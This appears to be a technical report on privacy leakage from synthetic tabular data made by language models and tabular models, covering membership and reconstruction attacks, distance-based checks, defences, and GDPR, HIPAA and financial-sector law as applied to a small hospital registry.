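- Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested a tabular prediction model for memory of the rows used to fine-tune it. Their attack reached an AUC of 0.67 after training designed to cause memorisation, and the signal largely vanished under realistic training. That bears on fine-tuning rather than on rows in a prompt.

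A hospital that wants to use a current model therefore has no published figure to rely on. It could run the open-source library on its own synthetic data if it held back some patients' records to serve as non-members. With only 64 patients, this would leave significantly fewer records for generating the data, and the result would be noisy.

### What membership tests leave out

At the same AUC, a membership inference attack could harm the registry's patients far more than it could harm people in a general census sample, because being in the census sample reveals little about a person.

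Membership inference assumes that the attacker already holds the record and wants to know only whether it was used. An insurer with a medical report fits this assumption, but the neighbour of the 71-year-old from TR19 does not, because the neighbour knows only the quasi-identifiers and wants to learn the record's other values.

The neighbour's attack is called attribute inference, or reconstruction if the aim is to fill in every missing column. Byun and colleagues list both among the risks they did not measure. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, define the attack as a function that takes the synthetic table and a person's known columns and returns a guess at the hidden ones. A simple version trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict a column such as the laboratory value from age, postcode and date, then applies it to the neighbour's target. Golob and colleagues tried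 14 attacks on 13 ways of protecting a table and found that the choice of protection mattered far more than the choice of attack. Their methods won a 2025 competition run by NIST.

An attacker can reconstruct hidden values even when the generator has copied nothing, because a good synthetic table preserves the relationships that make those values predictable. To separate this from memorisation, Golob and colleagues attacked both people whose records went into the generator (members) and people from the same population whose records did not (non-members). They scored each guess on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives more credit for rare values. Attacks on synthetic data from Synthpop, a statistical generator, scored 73.7 for members and 72.1 for non-members, so members were barely more exposed than non-members. For the diffusion model TabDDPM, the scores were 86.4 and 72.9, which means it had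 also memorised details of individual members. A membership test would detect that memorisation, but not that an attacker could use either table to infer hidden values for non-members.

The two kinds of attack also identify partly different people. For TabDDPM's table, Golob and colleagues split 10,000 members at the median score of each attack, and 3,269 fell in the upper half for one and the lower half for the other. If the two scores were unrelated, the number would be about 5,000, so they partly overlap. A distance-based membership attack tended to find typical people with rare hidden values whose records the generator had nearly copied. Reconstruction tended to find unusual people, more often women and members of racial minorities, whose records the generator had imitated without copying.

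None of the 13 methods was a language model, and nobody has measured on the same scale how well a neighbour could infer the TR19 patient's laboratory value from rows a hosted model generated.

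## Copied digits that ordinary privacy checks miss

Many organisations measure how closely their synthetic rows resemble the real ones instead of running a membership attack, which takes far more computing. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the privacy claims for several recent diffusion and language-model generators from leading machine-learning conferences rest on similarity scores alone. A table can pass a similarity check and still leak private information, and these checks are poorly suited to detecting one of the ways language models leak.

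### Distance to the closest record

The distance to the closest record, or DCR, is the distance between a synthetic row and the real row most like it, so an exact copy has a DCR of zero. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) describe the usual calculation, which adds the straight-line distance across the numerical columns to the number of categorical columns that differ.

A small distance doesn't prove copying, because two real patients can also resemble each other. The publisher therefore sets aside some real patients, *H*, whose records the generator never receives, and measures how close they lie to the records it does receive, *T*. The synthetic table *S* passes if

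$$Q_{5\%}\big(d(S,T)\big) \ge Q_{5\%}\big(d(H,T)\big),$$

where *d(S,T)* lists each synthetic row's distance to its nearest row in *T*, and *Q* picks the value that 5% of the list falls below. In other words, the closest synthetic rows must be no closer to the real patients than other real patients are.

Nothing below that 5% mark affects the test's result. A hospital's published table of 1,000 synthetic patients could pass even if more than 40 were exact copies of people in the registry. Some publishers also count identical rows, which would catch those copies but not copies with one decimal place changed.

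Some researchers report the average of these distances as a privacy score. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes measuring the share of synthetic rows that lie closer to a record the generator used than to one it didn't, and treats a share near 50% as reassuring. All of these measures reduce the table to one figure, so a few exposed patients barely affect it.

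### Tables that passed and still leaked

Yao and colleagues compared the DCR test with membership attacks on more than 10,000 synthetic tables. They used three datasets (two census tables and a bank's marketing records) and three generators: CTGAN, a Bayesian network (which models how columns depend on one another) and a simple method that draws each column separately. In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and generator, every table passed both the DCR test and a stricter test that added two related measures. The highest failure rate on the stricter test was 12%, for the Bayesian network on UK census data.

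The attack targets one person at a time. The attacker trains 1,000 generators on similar data, half of them with that person's record included, and learns how the record changes the output. For some of the 100 unusual people targeted in each combination, the attack reached an AUC above 0.8 on tables that had passed the privacy checks. Dropping the failed tables from the UK census test made no meaningful difference to the attack's success.

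Choosing unusual people could exaggerate the danger. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 13 privacy experts advised against measuring only a pre-selected "vulnerable" group. But Yao and colleagues also ran their attack on all 1,000 people in one Adult census sample. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, though every table passed. They tested each person on 1,000 tables, so random guessing would almost never reach 0.6.

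The average distance was no better a guide. Tables from two diffusion models all passed, yet on most of them an attack that used only the synthetic data identified over 5% of members with no false positives. For TabDDPM, tables further from the real data leaked slightly more, if anything (correlation 0.47). Ten tables are too few for a firm conclusion, but the correlation doesn't support using distance as a measure of safety.

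Only one person in the Adult table has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When CTGAN trained on that person's record, 92% of its synthetic tables contained the value, and when it trained without the record, none did. Anyone who saw the value would therefore know that the person was in the training data. The check misses this leak because the rows containing the value were not the closest to that person's record, since country is only one of 15 columns and the others differed.

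TR19 could reveal the registry's 71-year-old in the same way. It would be weaker evidence of copying if it came from a hosted language model, which was trained on text about Cornwall and could generate TR19 even if it weren't in the registry.

This attacker has a large sample of similar data and the means to train a thousand generators, which a curious neighbour would not have. Still, the expert panel agreed that publishers should not use similarity scores alone to report privacy. Failing a similarity check is a good reason to withhold a table, since it usually means gross copying, but passing is weak evidence that the table is safe.

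Deleting synthetic rows that lie too close to real ones can also leak information. If someone can generate a very large table and one plausible row never appears, its absence suggests that a filter removed it because it matches a real person. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes a stronger attack on products that let users generate tables repeatedly and view the similarity scores. The attack reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outlying real records, mainly from the scores. A hospital that publishes one table and keeps its scores private would not face this attack.

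### Comparing rows as text

A language model writes a laboratory value one piece of text at a time, so it can copy most of the digits and change the first. The new number may be numerically far from the original even though most of its characters match. LevAtt, the text-comparing attack in *When Tables Leak*, looks for such copies.

LevAtt uses the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The attacker writes each row as a string with a consistent number of decimal places and scores a person's record by

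$$f(x^*) = -\min_{s \in S} \ell(x^*, s),$$

where *ℓ* is the edit distance. This is the simplest membership score with edit distance in place of ordinary distance, so it needs no reference sample.

Suppose an insurer holds the file of the 71-year-old from TR19, and the synthetic table contains two rows, A and B:

| Column | Real patient | Row A | Edits | Row B | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 71 | 68 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
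| Postcode district | TR19 | TR18 | 1 | TS19 | 1 |
| Admission date | 2025-11-02 | 2025-10-21 | 3 | 2025-01-02 | 1 |
| Laboratory value | 487.9 | 455.2 | 3 | 187.9 | 1 |
| Outcome | died | died | 0 | died | 0 |
| Total | | | 9 | | 4 |

The patient's score is −min(9, 4) = −4, and it comes from Row B.

An ordinary distance measure ranks the two rows the other way round. It divides each age difference by the registry's 77-year range, each laboratory difference by its range of 523.5 and each date difference by 365 days. It then takes the straight-line distance and adds 1 because the postcode differs. This puts Row A 1.08 from the real patient and Row B 2.14 away. Row B describes someone 40 years younger in a different part of England, and a distance check would treat it as harmless.

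A score of −4 means little until the insurer compares it with other people's scores. The registry's rows are short, and every row contains "2025-", a decimal point and one of two outcomes, so even unrelated patients share many characters. *When Tables Leak* suggests taking the threshold from the middle of the range of scores. Formatting can also partly hide a copy. If the model wrote 487.9 as 487.900, the two extra zeros would add two edits.

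### Results for rows in a prompt

The researchers ran LevAtt on prompted models, using the same tables and sample sizes as Byun and colleagues. They report 315 runs for each model, but LLaMA failed on five tables and TabPFN on one, so LLaMA's average probably covers about 270 runs and TabPFN's about 306.

| Generator | Mean AUC, all runs | Members caught at 10% false positives, all runs | Mean AUC, 20 worst runs | Members caught with no false positives, 20 worst runs |
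|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 28% | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 13% | 0.60 | 1% |

If leakage from the registry matched that in LLaMA's 20 worst runs, an insurer could identify about 41 of the 64 patients without wrongly flagging anyone in a comparison group of the same size.

Selecting the worst runs inflates the score by chance, and so does selecting the best of 13 attacks. An attack that guessed at random would average roughly 0.6 across its 20 luckiest runs. GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.60 is therefore not evidence of a serious leak, but 0.97 is too high to be due to chance.

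In several TabPFN runs, LevAtt separated members from non-members perfectly. In one of these, which used 128 rows from Moneyball, a table of baseball statistics, the three attacks based on ordinary distance or density failed to detect the leak. Across all the runs, those three attacks gave almost the same results as one another but different results from LevAtt, so a hospital that runs all three and finds nothing has learned little more than it would from running one.

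The perfect scores don't fit well with the paper's explanation that the leak comes from models writing numbers as strings of digits. TabPFN is not a language model, and the researchers gave it the data as numeric values. It may have repeated whole values in some columns while changing others. An exact repeat of a long value counts heavily in edit distance, but in an ordinary distance a large difference in another column can outweigh it. If so, LevAtt detects more than copied digits, which makes it a more useful test, but a high score doesn't prove that a model copied text.

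### Fine-tuned generators, larger releases and longer numbers

The researchers also attacked models they had fine-tuned on five public tables. They measured how useful the synthetic rows were by training a classifier on them and testing it on real rows.

| Generator | Language model inside | Attack AUC | Usefulness AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| RealTabFormer, modified | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.83 |
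| RealTabFormer, modified | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| RealTabFormer, modified | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| RealTabFormer, modified | Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| GReaT | GPT-2 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| TVAE | None | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| CTGAN | None | 0.49 | 0.85 |

RealTabFormer leaked the most. Its training includes a safeguard based on distance to the closest record, the usual privacy check, but this evidently didn't prevent this kind of leak. On the model's worst table, which contains protein measurements, LevAtt identified 35% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%.

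LevAtt found no leakage in the output of CTGAN or TVAE, but this doesn't show that either generator is safe. When Byun and colleagues used a wider set of attacks, TVAE leaked more than GPT-4o-mini.

*When Tables Leak* concludes that fine-tuning leaks less than putting rows in a prompt. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models mostly learned from thousands of rows, while the prompts held at most 128. A model fine-tuned on 64 patients might leak far more than the paper's fine-tuned models did on average.

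RealTabFormer was also the generator that leaked more as its output grew. The attack weakened when the researchers released only a quarter or half as many synthetic rows as there were real ones. Each extra row is another chance for a memorised record to appear, so a hospital that needs only 64 synthetic patient records has a reason not to publish 1,000.

The researchers tested longer strings of digits by creating tables of random ten-digit values and adding columns one at a time. LevAtt's success rose as rows got longer and levelled off at about 100 digits. The researchers infer that models memorise longer sequences more readily. Longer rows also give the attacker more characters to compare, so the attack would probably improve even if the model copied at a constant rate. *TabPATE* (2026), which attacked models' predictions rather than synthetic rows, also found that tables with more columns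 tended to leak more.

Under either explanation, account numbers, precise timestamps and long decimals are a risk for hospitals. A registry row has only 16 digits, including the year, which is near the low end of the range. A table with 20 laboratory results per patient would be much more exposed.

### Whether larger models leak more

*When Tables Leak* claims that leakage grows with model size, but describes the sizes of TabPFN and GPT-4o-mini as undisclosed.

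TabPFN's size is known, and it undermines the claim. *TabOmics* (2026) reports that TabPFN has about as many parameters as its own model, which has 7.3 million. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's parameter count, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o mini* notes, but *Mini but Mighty* reports that the company described the model as roughly the size of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. By that estimate, GPT-4o-mini is about 1,100 times as large as TabPFN, yet it leaked less.

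The fine-tuned models don't show the pattern either. RealTabFormer leaked most with GPT-2, its original and smallest language model, and least with Mistral, the largest. This isn't good evidence that small models leak more, because the researchers kept settings designed for GPT-2, and Mistral learned the tables too poorly to leak much.

Other work also finds serious leakage from small models. *TabPATE* reports an attack on predictions for a table of German credit records that reached an AUC of 0.88 against TabPFN 2.5 and 0.74 against a version of Google's Gemini. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026), attacks on two newer tabular models approached 100% accuracy for the most vulnerable records. The attacks in both papers used the models' predictions, so their figures can't be compared with LevAtt's.

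Size may still affect leakage among models of the same kind. Testing this would require giving identical prompts to several sizes of one model family, which *When Tables Leak* doesn't do. Its results are not a reason for a hospital to choose a small hosted model to protect privacy.

### Changing digits after or during generation

*When Tables Leak* proposes two defences. The first, Digit Modifier, alters the finished table. It goes through every numerical value and changes each digit with probability

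$$p = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})\,\frac{|x|}{M},$$

where *x* is the value and *M* is the largest value in its column. The publisher chooses the two limits. With limits of 0 and 0.2 and a largest laboratory value of 611.5, each digit of Row B's 187.9 would have a 6% chance of changing. All four digits would survive 78% of the time, so this setting would usually leave the copied ending intact.

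The researchers tested the method on artificial values averaging 300 with a standard deviation of 5, where the attack had an AUC above 0.83. More noise reduced the attack's success but quickly made the table unrealistic. For example, changing the first digit of 300 to a 4 produces 400, which is 20 standard deviations above the average, and the method has no way to rule out values that high.

According to the paper's appendix, the method replaces each chosen digit with the next one up, and 9 with 0. An attacker who knew this could count a digit one higher as a match and recover much of the signal. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the defence.

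The second defence, the Tendency-based Logit Processor (TLP), acts while the model is generating text. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. TLP rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, raises each to the power 1/*t*, and stretches them back to their original range before the model picks a token. When *t* is above 1, the tokens keep their ranking but the highest scores move closer together.

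Suppose a model has generated "48" and is about to generate the next digit of 487.9. The lowest score in its vocabulary is 0, the digit 6 scores 16 and the memorised 7 scores 20. Before the change, the model is about 55 times as likely to generate 7 as 6. With *t* = 2, the score for 6 rises to 17.9 and the ratio falls to about eight. The model often still generates 7, but it is much less likely to reproduce a long run of memorised digits. Each altered digit also becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can keep the rest of the row consistent, which Digit Modifier cannot do.

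The paper tests TLP on RealTabFormer with the artificial table and the protein table. LevAtt's AUC fell from as high as 0.79 to 0.55, while one measure of overall similarity to the real data hardly changed. Prediction suffered more, as models trained on the protected protein data made larger errors than those trained on unprotected synthetic data. The paper describes this loss as reasonable.

The researchers kept increasing *t* until LevAtt's score fell below 0.55, so the fall to that level is less impressive than it looks. They do not report whether other attacks also became weaker, and neither defence offers a mathematical guarantee. They tested both defences only on a fine-tuned model, although they present them partly as an answer to leakage from prompts.

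A hospital that uses a closed-source API can apply Digit Modifier to the table it receives, but only the provider could apply TLP. TLP needs the score of every token in the vocabulary and must change those scores before the model selects each token. Closed APIs return the generated text and, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. By then the model has already generated the digit and used it to select the next one.

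Temperature is the closest setting that some APIs offer. Raising it above 1 also narrows the gaps between token scores, but it shrinks them all by the same factor. Byun and colleagues tested only temperatures of 1.0 and below, so their results don't show whether a higher temperature would reduce copying or how much it would harm the synthetic data.

A programmer might try to imitate TLP by requesting one token at a time, adjusting the few probabilities the API returns, and choosing the token locally. At 20 tokens per row, 1,000 synthetic patients would take 20,000 calls, each with real patients' rows in the prompt. To protect the output, the hospital would send the provider far more copies of the registry.

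## When records count as personal data, before and after synthesis

Before a hospital sends the registry to a hosted model, it needs to know whether the law allows it to share those rows with an outside company. After the model returns a synthetic table, the hospital needs to know whether privacy law still applies to that table. These questions need separate answers, because a good contract with the provider doesn't make the synthetic rows anonymous, and an unlawful upload remains unlawful even if they are.

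### "We removed the names, so the data are anonymous"

Lawyers distinguish three terms that analysts often treat as interchangeable:

- Pseudonymised data are records that nobody can tie to a particular person without additional information, such as a key linking code numbers to names, which the holder keeps separately. The term comes from the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law.
- De-identified data is mainly an American term. In the US health-privacy law HIPAA, it means health information that meets one of two standards, even if a small risk of identification remains.
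- Anonymous data do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the GDPR does not apply to them.

The hospital has deleted names and patient numbers from the registry, but it still has the patients' files and could match each row by its admission date and laboratory value. In the hospital's own hands, the registry is at best pseudonymised. An analyst who calls it anonymous is making an argument with three premises:

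1. The registry contains no names or patient numbers.
2. A row without a name or number cannot identify anyone.
3. Nobody who might see the rows has other information that would identify the patients.

Only the claim about names and numbers is true. Identification doesn't require a name, according to *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The guidelines define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, only one person may be doing both. The quasi-identifiers in the TR19 row can single out one patient in the same way.

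Whether anyone has the missing information depends on who might see the rows. The EDPB lists neighbours, rogue employees, journalists and cybercriminals among the people a hospital may need to consider. A neighbour who remembers the ambulance already knows enough to identify the patient. A stranger could search the death notices in a local newspaper, which often give an age and a village.

The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. A contract that forbids the recipient to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB would accept it only as a supplement to technical measures. The EDPB gives more weight to a legal ban, as long as there is no evidence that the people it binds would ignore it.

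The argument also assumes that all 64 patients are equally hard to recognise. A 50-year-old from a large city may be safe, but the six-year-old and the 71-year-old are not. The EDPB would call the table anonymous only if the likelihood of identification were insignificant for every person in it.

The analyst could be right about a different table. The EDPB suggests that measurements from many patients of a bodily state that changes over time may be impossible to link to other data if they come without demographic details. A registry reduced to laboratory values and outcomes would be much closer to anonymous, but it couldn't be used to study how the disease varies with age.

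### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA covers most American hospitals and health insurers, and the companies that handle patients' data for them. An American hospital with the same registry could send it to any provider without a special agreement if it first de-identified the rows. The US health department, HHS, describes two ways to de-identify data.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. With ZIP codes in place of postcode districts, the registry's columns would change as follows:

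| Column | What Safe Harbor allows |
|---|---|
| Age | The exact age up to 89, then a single group for 90 or older |
| ZIP code | The first three digits if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, otherwise 000 |
| Admission date | The year |
| Laboratory value | The exact value, unless the hospital knows it could identify someone |
| Outcome | "Survived" or "died", without a date of death |

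The neighbour could no longer identify the 71-year-old from the date the ambulance came. But the laboratory value of 487.9 would remain in the record, and an insurer could still match it to a medical report.

Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge decides what to change. The expert must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. This suits a registry that needs its dates, because the expert might, for example, shift them by a few weeks. The finding also depends on the recipient, so an expert who approved the rows for one provider would have to reassess the risk before the hospital published them.

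HHS accepts that both HIPAA de-identification methods leave some risk of identification. "De-identified" is therefore a weaker standard than "anonymous" is in Europe, and a table that meets Safe Harbor could still be personal data under the GDPR.

HIPAA also has a middle category, the limited data set, which can keep full dates and ZIP codes but not names or street addresses. A hospital may share one for research under a data use agreement. Researchers must make sure that any agent who handles the data accepts the same restrictions, so they can't just paste the table into an ordinary language-model account.

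### What a business associate agreement covers

Most hospitals that use a hosted model won't de-identify the rows first, because that would remove the detail they want the model to imitate. They can instead sign a business associate agreement with the provider, which lets them send the rows for purposes that HIPAA allows, but the rows still count as identifiable.

API customers do not need an enterprise contract to get OpenAI's standard agreement, and an eligible organisation's administrator can accept it online. But self-service enrolment requires a history of API use, so a research group that opens an account for one project may not qualify.

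According to OpenAI's *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* (2026), a customer that has signed a business associate agreement must also have either zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring on its account. It may then send health data to the listed interfaces, which include chat completions and the Responses API, "even if data is retained". A hospital with Modified Abuse Monitoring could therefore comply with HIPAA while OpenAI stored its responses for a month. Some people may wrongly take "HIPAA-eligible" to mean that no data is retained.

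The same applies if OpenAI moves a customer from ZDR to Safety Retention. OpenAI still allows that customer to send health data to the eligible interfaces.

The hospital's contract may cover less than the list. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* defines the eligible services as its Zero Retention API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and anything else OpenAI explicitly identifies as eligible. The hospital should check that its own contract and the current list both cover the interface its script calls.

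Other exclusions concern individual features or products:

- OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* excludes ChatGPT tasks that start automatically after activity in a connected app.
- Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* warns that a standard Claude Enterprise plan has no coverage until the account's primary owner turns on the HIPAA settings and accepts the agreement.
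- Consumer accounts fall outside these commercial agreements, so an analyst who tests the prompt in a personal account discloses the rows without one.

HHS lets a hospital use a business associate to de-identify its records only if their agreement authorises this. If the hospital wants a synthetic table in order to have data that HIPAA doesn't cover, the provider's model is arguably doing part of the de-identification. The hospital could argue that it de-identifies the records itself and uses the model as a tool, but adding a sentence to the agreement that authorises the work would be easier than disputing the point.

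### American financial records

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs how American lenders and other financial companies handle customers' information. Its privacy rules protect "nonpublic personal information", which includes what a customer writes on a loan application and what the lender learns from the account. The rules exclude information that does not identify a consumer, such as "blind data" without account numbers, names or addresses.

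That example comes closer to the analyst's argument than anything in HIPAA or the GDPR, but the rule still depends on whether the information identifies a consumer. A mortgage table might list ZIP codes, loan amounts and closing dates without names. Many American counties publish mortgage records that include all three along with the borrower's name, so someone might be able to match the table's rows to borrowers. A lender that sent those columns to a provider would be unwise to rely on the example.

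A lender must normally let customers opt out before it shares their information with an unrelated company, but it usually doesn't need to if the company is performing services for it. The lender must have told customers about such sharing, and the contract must stop the company from using the information for anything else. A provider's promise not to train on API data meets part of that contract requirement, but a right to keep prompts for its own safety research might conflict with it.

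The Act's security rules also apply. Nonbank lenders must follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires them to choose suppliers that can protect customer information, secure that protection by contract, and reassess the suppliers periodically. If an intruder obtains unencrypted information about 500 or more customers, the lender must notify the Commission within 30 days of discovering it. Banks have similar duties to their own regulators. A forgotten batch file of loan applications could trigger these duties even if the lender never publishes any synthetic data.

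### Controllers, processors and *EDPS v SRB*

The GDPR gives the main responsibility to the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A European hospital that calls an API to make synthetic patients is a controller, and the company running the model is normally its processor. The hospital needs a legal basis, an exemption that permits the use of health data, and a contract that binds the provider to its instructions. If the rows leave the European Economic Area, it must also follow the rules on international transfers. The UK kept this structure after leaving the EU, so the registry's hospital in Britain has much the same duties.

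A hospital that meets these conditions may send identifiable rows. It would have far less to do if the rows stopped being personal data when they reached the provider, which has no patient files. The argument that they might stop being personal data rests mainly on one case.

In June 2017, EU authorities put a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular, into resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency, and sold it to Santander. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the EU's highest court, recounts what followed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the agency responsible, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced the commenters' identities with codes and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, the accounting firm it had hired for a valuation. Several commenters complained that nobody had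 told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled that decision in 2023.

The EDPS (2025) argued before the higher court that the comments were personal data because the SRB could identify who wrote them, even if Deloitte could never obtain the key. The judges did not accept this as a general rule. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), they reasoned that the legal test of "means reasonably likely to be used" would be pointless if pseudonymised data were personal for everyone in every case. However, Deloitte would fall outside the rules only if it could not reverse the pseudonymisation.

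In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EDPS still won on the duty to inform. The CJEU held that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether that organisation can identify people. The SRB therefore had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The ruling interprets the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

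The ruling gives the hospital little help with an API. The hospital must tell patients which provider, or at least which category of company, receives their data. And in the EDPB's view, a processor cannot rely on its own inability to identify anyone. When one organisation processes data for another, the EDPB assesses the data from the controller's perspective, because controllers could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing. So if the hospital can identify the patients, the provider is handling personal data.

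A provider could object that the SRB had hired Deloitte too, and that the Court accepted that the comments might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. But Deloitte's role was probably different, because EU law required an independent valuer, which decides for itself how to do the valuation. The EDPB illustrates this distinction with two examples. An agency that analyses customer records for a retailer shares the retailer's perspective, while a research institute that receives patients' records from a hospital and decides for itself how to use them has its own perspective. A provider whose hosted model writes rows to order resembles the agency.

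Abuse-monitoring logs are a less clear case. A provider that keeps a copy of the prompts to protect its service is arguably pursuing its own purpose, and so becomes a controller for that copy. The provider's own means of identifying people would then matter. This may change little for the registry, because a reviewer who sees "71, TR19, 2025-11-02, died" can search for a death notice as easily as anyone else.

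The EDPB's text is a draft, and its consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Courts could also disagree with the text, but a hospital that relied today on its provider not knowing who the patients are would go against its regulator's published view.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing its reading of the ruling into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means it was reasonably likely to use to identify anyone. Passing the information to someone who could identify people would make it personal data only for the recipient.

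The regulators EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject a change that would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" and that they considered inconsistent with the Court's rulings. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) notes in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the Commission's approach in a document dated 20 February.

The Council of the European Union's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), took nearly the opposite position on transfers. Under the draft, if an organisation makes impersonal data available to someone who can identify the people in them, the data may become personal for both the organisation and the recipient. The draft also included a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation. The Council explained in a separate paper that this article would have the EDPB issue an opinion on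 when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people.

EU member states agreed their final position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it keeps the existing definition of personal data, and negotiations could not start until the Parliament had settled its own position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify when someone counts as identifiable.

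The hospital would have kept its duties even under the Commission's version, because it can identify its patients. The change would have mattered more to a research partner that received coded rows, or to a provider claiming that its logs contained no personal data.

### Banks and DORA

A European bank has further duties whether or not its rows are personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial companies buy digital services. A bank that stripped every identifying column from a loan table before calling an API would still have to comply.

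The bank stays fully responsible for the work it outsources and must record the contract in a register that its supervisor can inspect. The contract must state where the provider will deliver the service and process the data, and require advance notice of any change. It must ensure that the bank can get its data back if the provider becomes insolvent. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank needs wider rights to inspect the provider and a tested plan for leaving it.

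Generating rows to test a new form is unlikely to be a critical function. Generating data for a fraud-detection model might be one if the bank would struggle to operate the model without that data. In either case, an analyst who opens an account with a company card and accepts the standard terms has probably bypassed the register. British banks follow their own regulators' outsourcing rules, which impose similar requirements.

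### Testing the synthetic table

The EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymity, which the hospital can apply to the synthetic table once the model returns it. The hospital can treat the table as anonymous if it meets all three. If it fails any, the hospital must investigate whether that failure could let someone identify a patient. The wording for linkage follows *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry.

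| Criterion | The table meets it if | How the synthetic registry could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | It has no unique combination of values that relates to a single person | A row repeats the TR19 patient's record |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset | A row with slightly changed values still matches one patient's medical report |
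| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it | An insurer learns that an applicant was in the registry |

Nearly every synthetic row will be unique, since few will share the same combination of age, district, date and laboratory value. On a natural reading, this doesn't fail the test for isolation, because an invented row relates to nobody. The hospital therefore has to look for rows copied from real patients' records, which do relate to someone, rather than just count unique rows.

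The inference test needs the most care. The EDPB calls an inference specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the table being tested, and could not come from general knowledge or data about the wider population. For example, a synthetic loan table might show that people with a certain mix of income and debt often default, and a bank might apply this to a new applicant who was never in the real data. The inference may harm the applicant, but it does not make the table personal data.

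To tell a general pattern from a leak, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the output. Let *D* be the registry, *D′* the registry without the TR19 patient, and *A* the process that generates the table. If the neighbour can guess the patient's laboratory value equally well from *A(D)* and *A(D′)*, the guess does not depend on that patient's record. One way to measure the difference is

$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid A(D)] - \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid A(D')].$$

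In an invented example, the neighbour might guess the value to within ten units from 40 of 100 tables made with the patient's record and from 8 of 100 made without it. The difference of 0.32 in success rate would be strong evidence of a leak. Golob and colleagues compare members with non-members on the same principle.

The comparison requires many tables because a hosted model's output varies from run to run. Testing all 64 patients would take 6,500 tables, with 100 generated from the full data and 100 with each patient left out. Each patient's row would go to the provider at least 6,400 times, so trying to prove that the output was anonymous would greatly increase how much patient data the hospital sent out.

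### What a successful membership attack implies

The EDPB mentions membership inference by name. In its example, someone can infer from an anonymised dataset about a rowing club that Alex was in the original data and therefore belongs to the club. In the registry, the same inference would reveal that one known person has a rare disease. This could affect an insurance decision, and the insurer could not have inferred it from facts about the wider population.

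The EDPB asks whether a technique gives a result accurate enough, and with enough confidence in the circumstances, for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. The law sets no limit on an attack's AUC, and success against a single person can be enough. A table that lets an attacker recognise three of the 64 patients with certainty would therefore fail this test, even if the attack's AUC is close to that of random guessing.

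A higher AUC may matter less if the attacker cannot tell which guesses are correct. The EDPB does not count it as a breach of the inference criterion when an attacker infers salaries from data about a large organisation's staff and is right about one employee, but doesn't know which. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate therefore matches the legal test more closely than AUC does.

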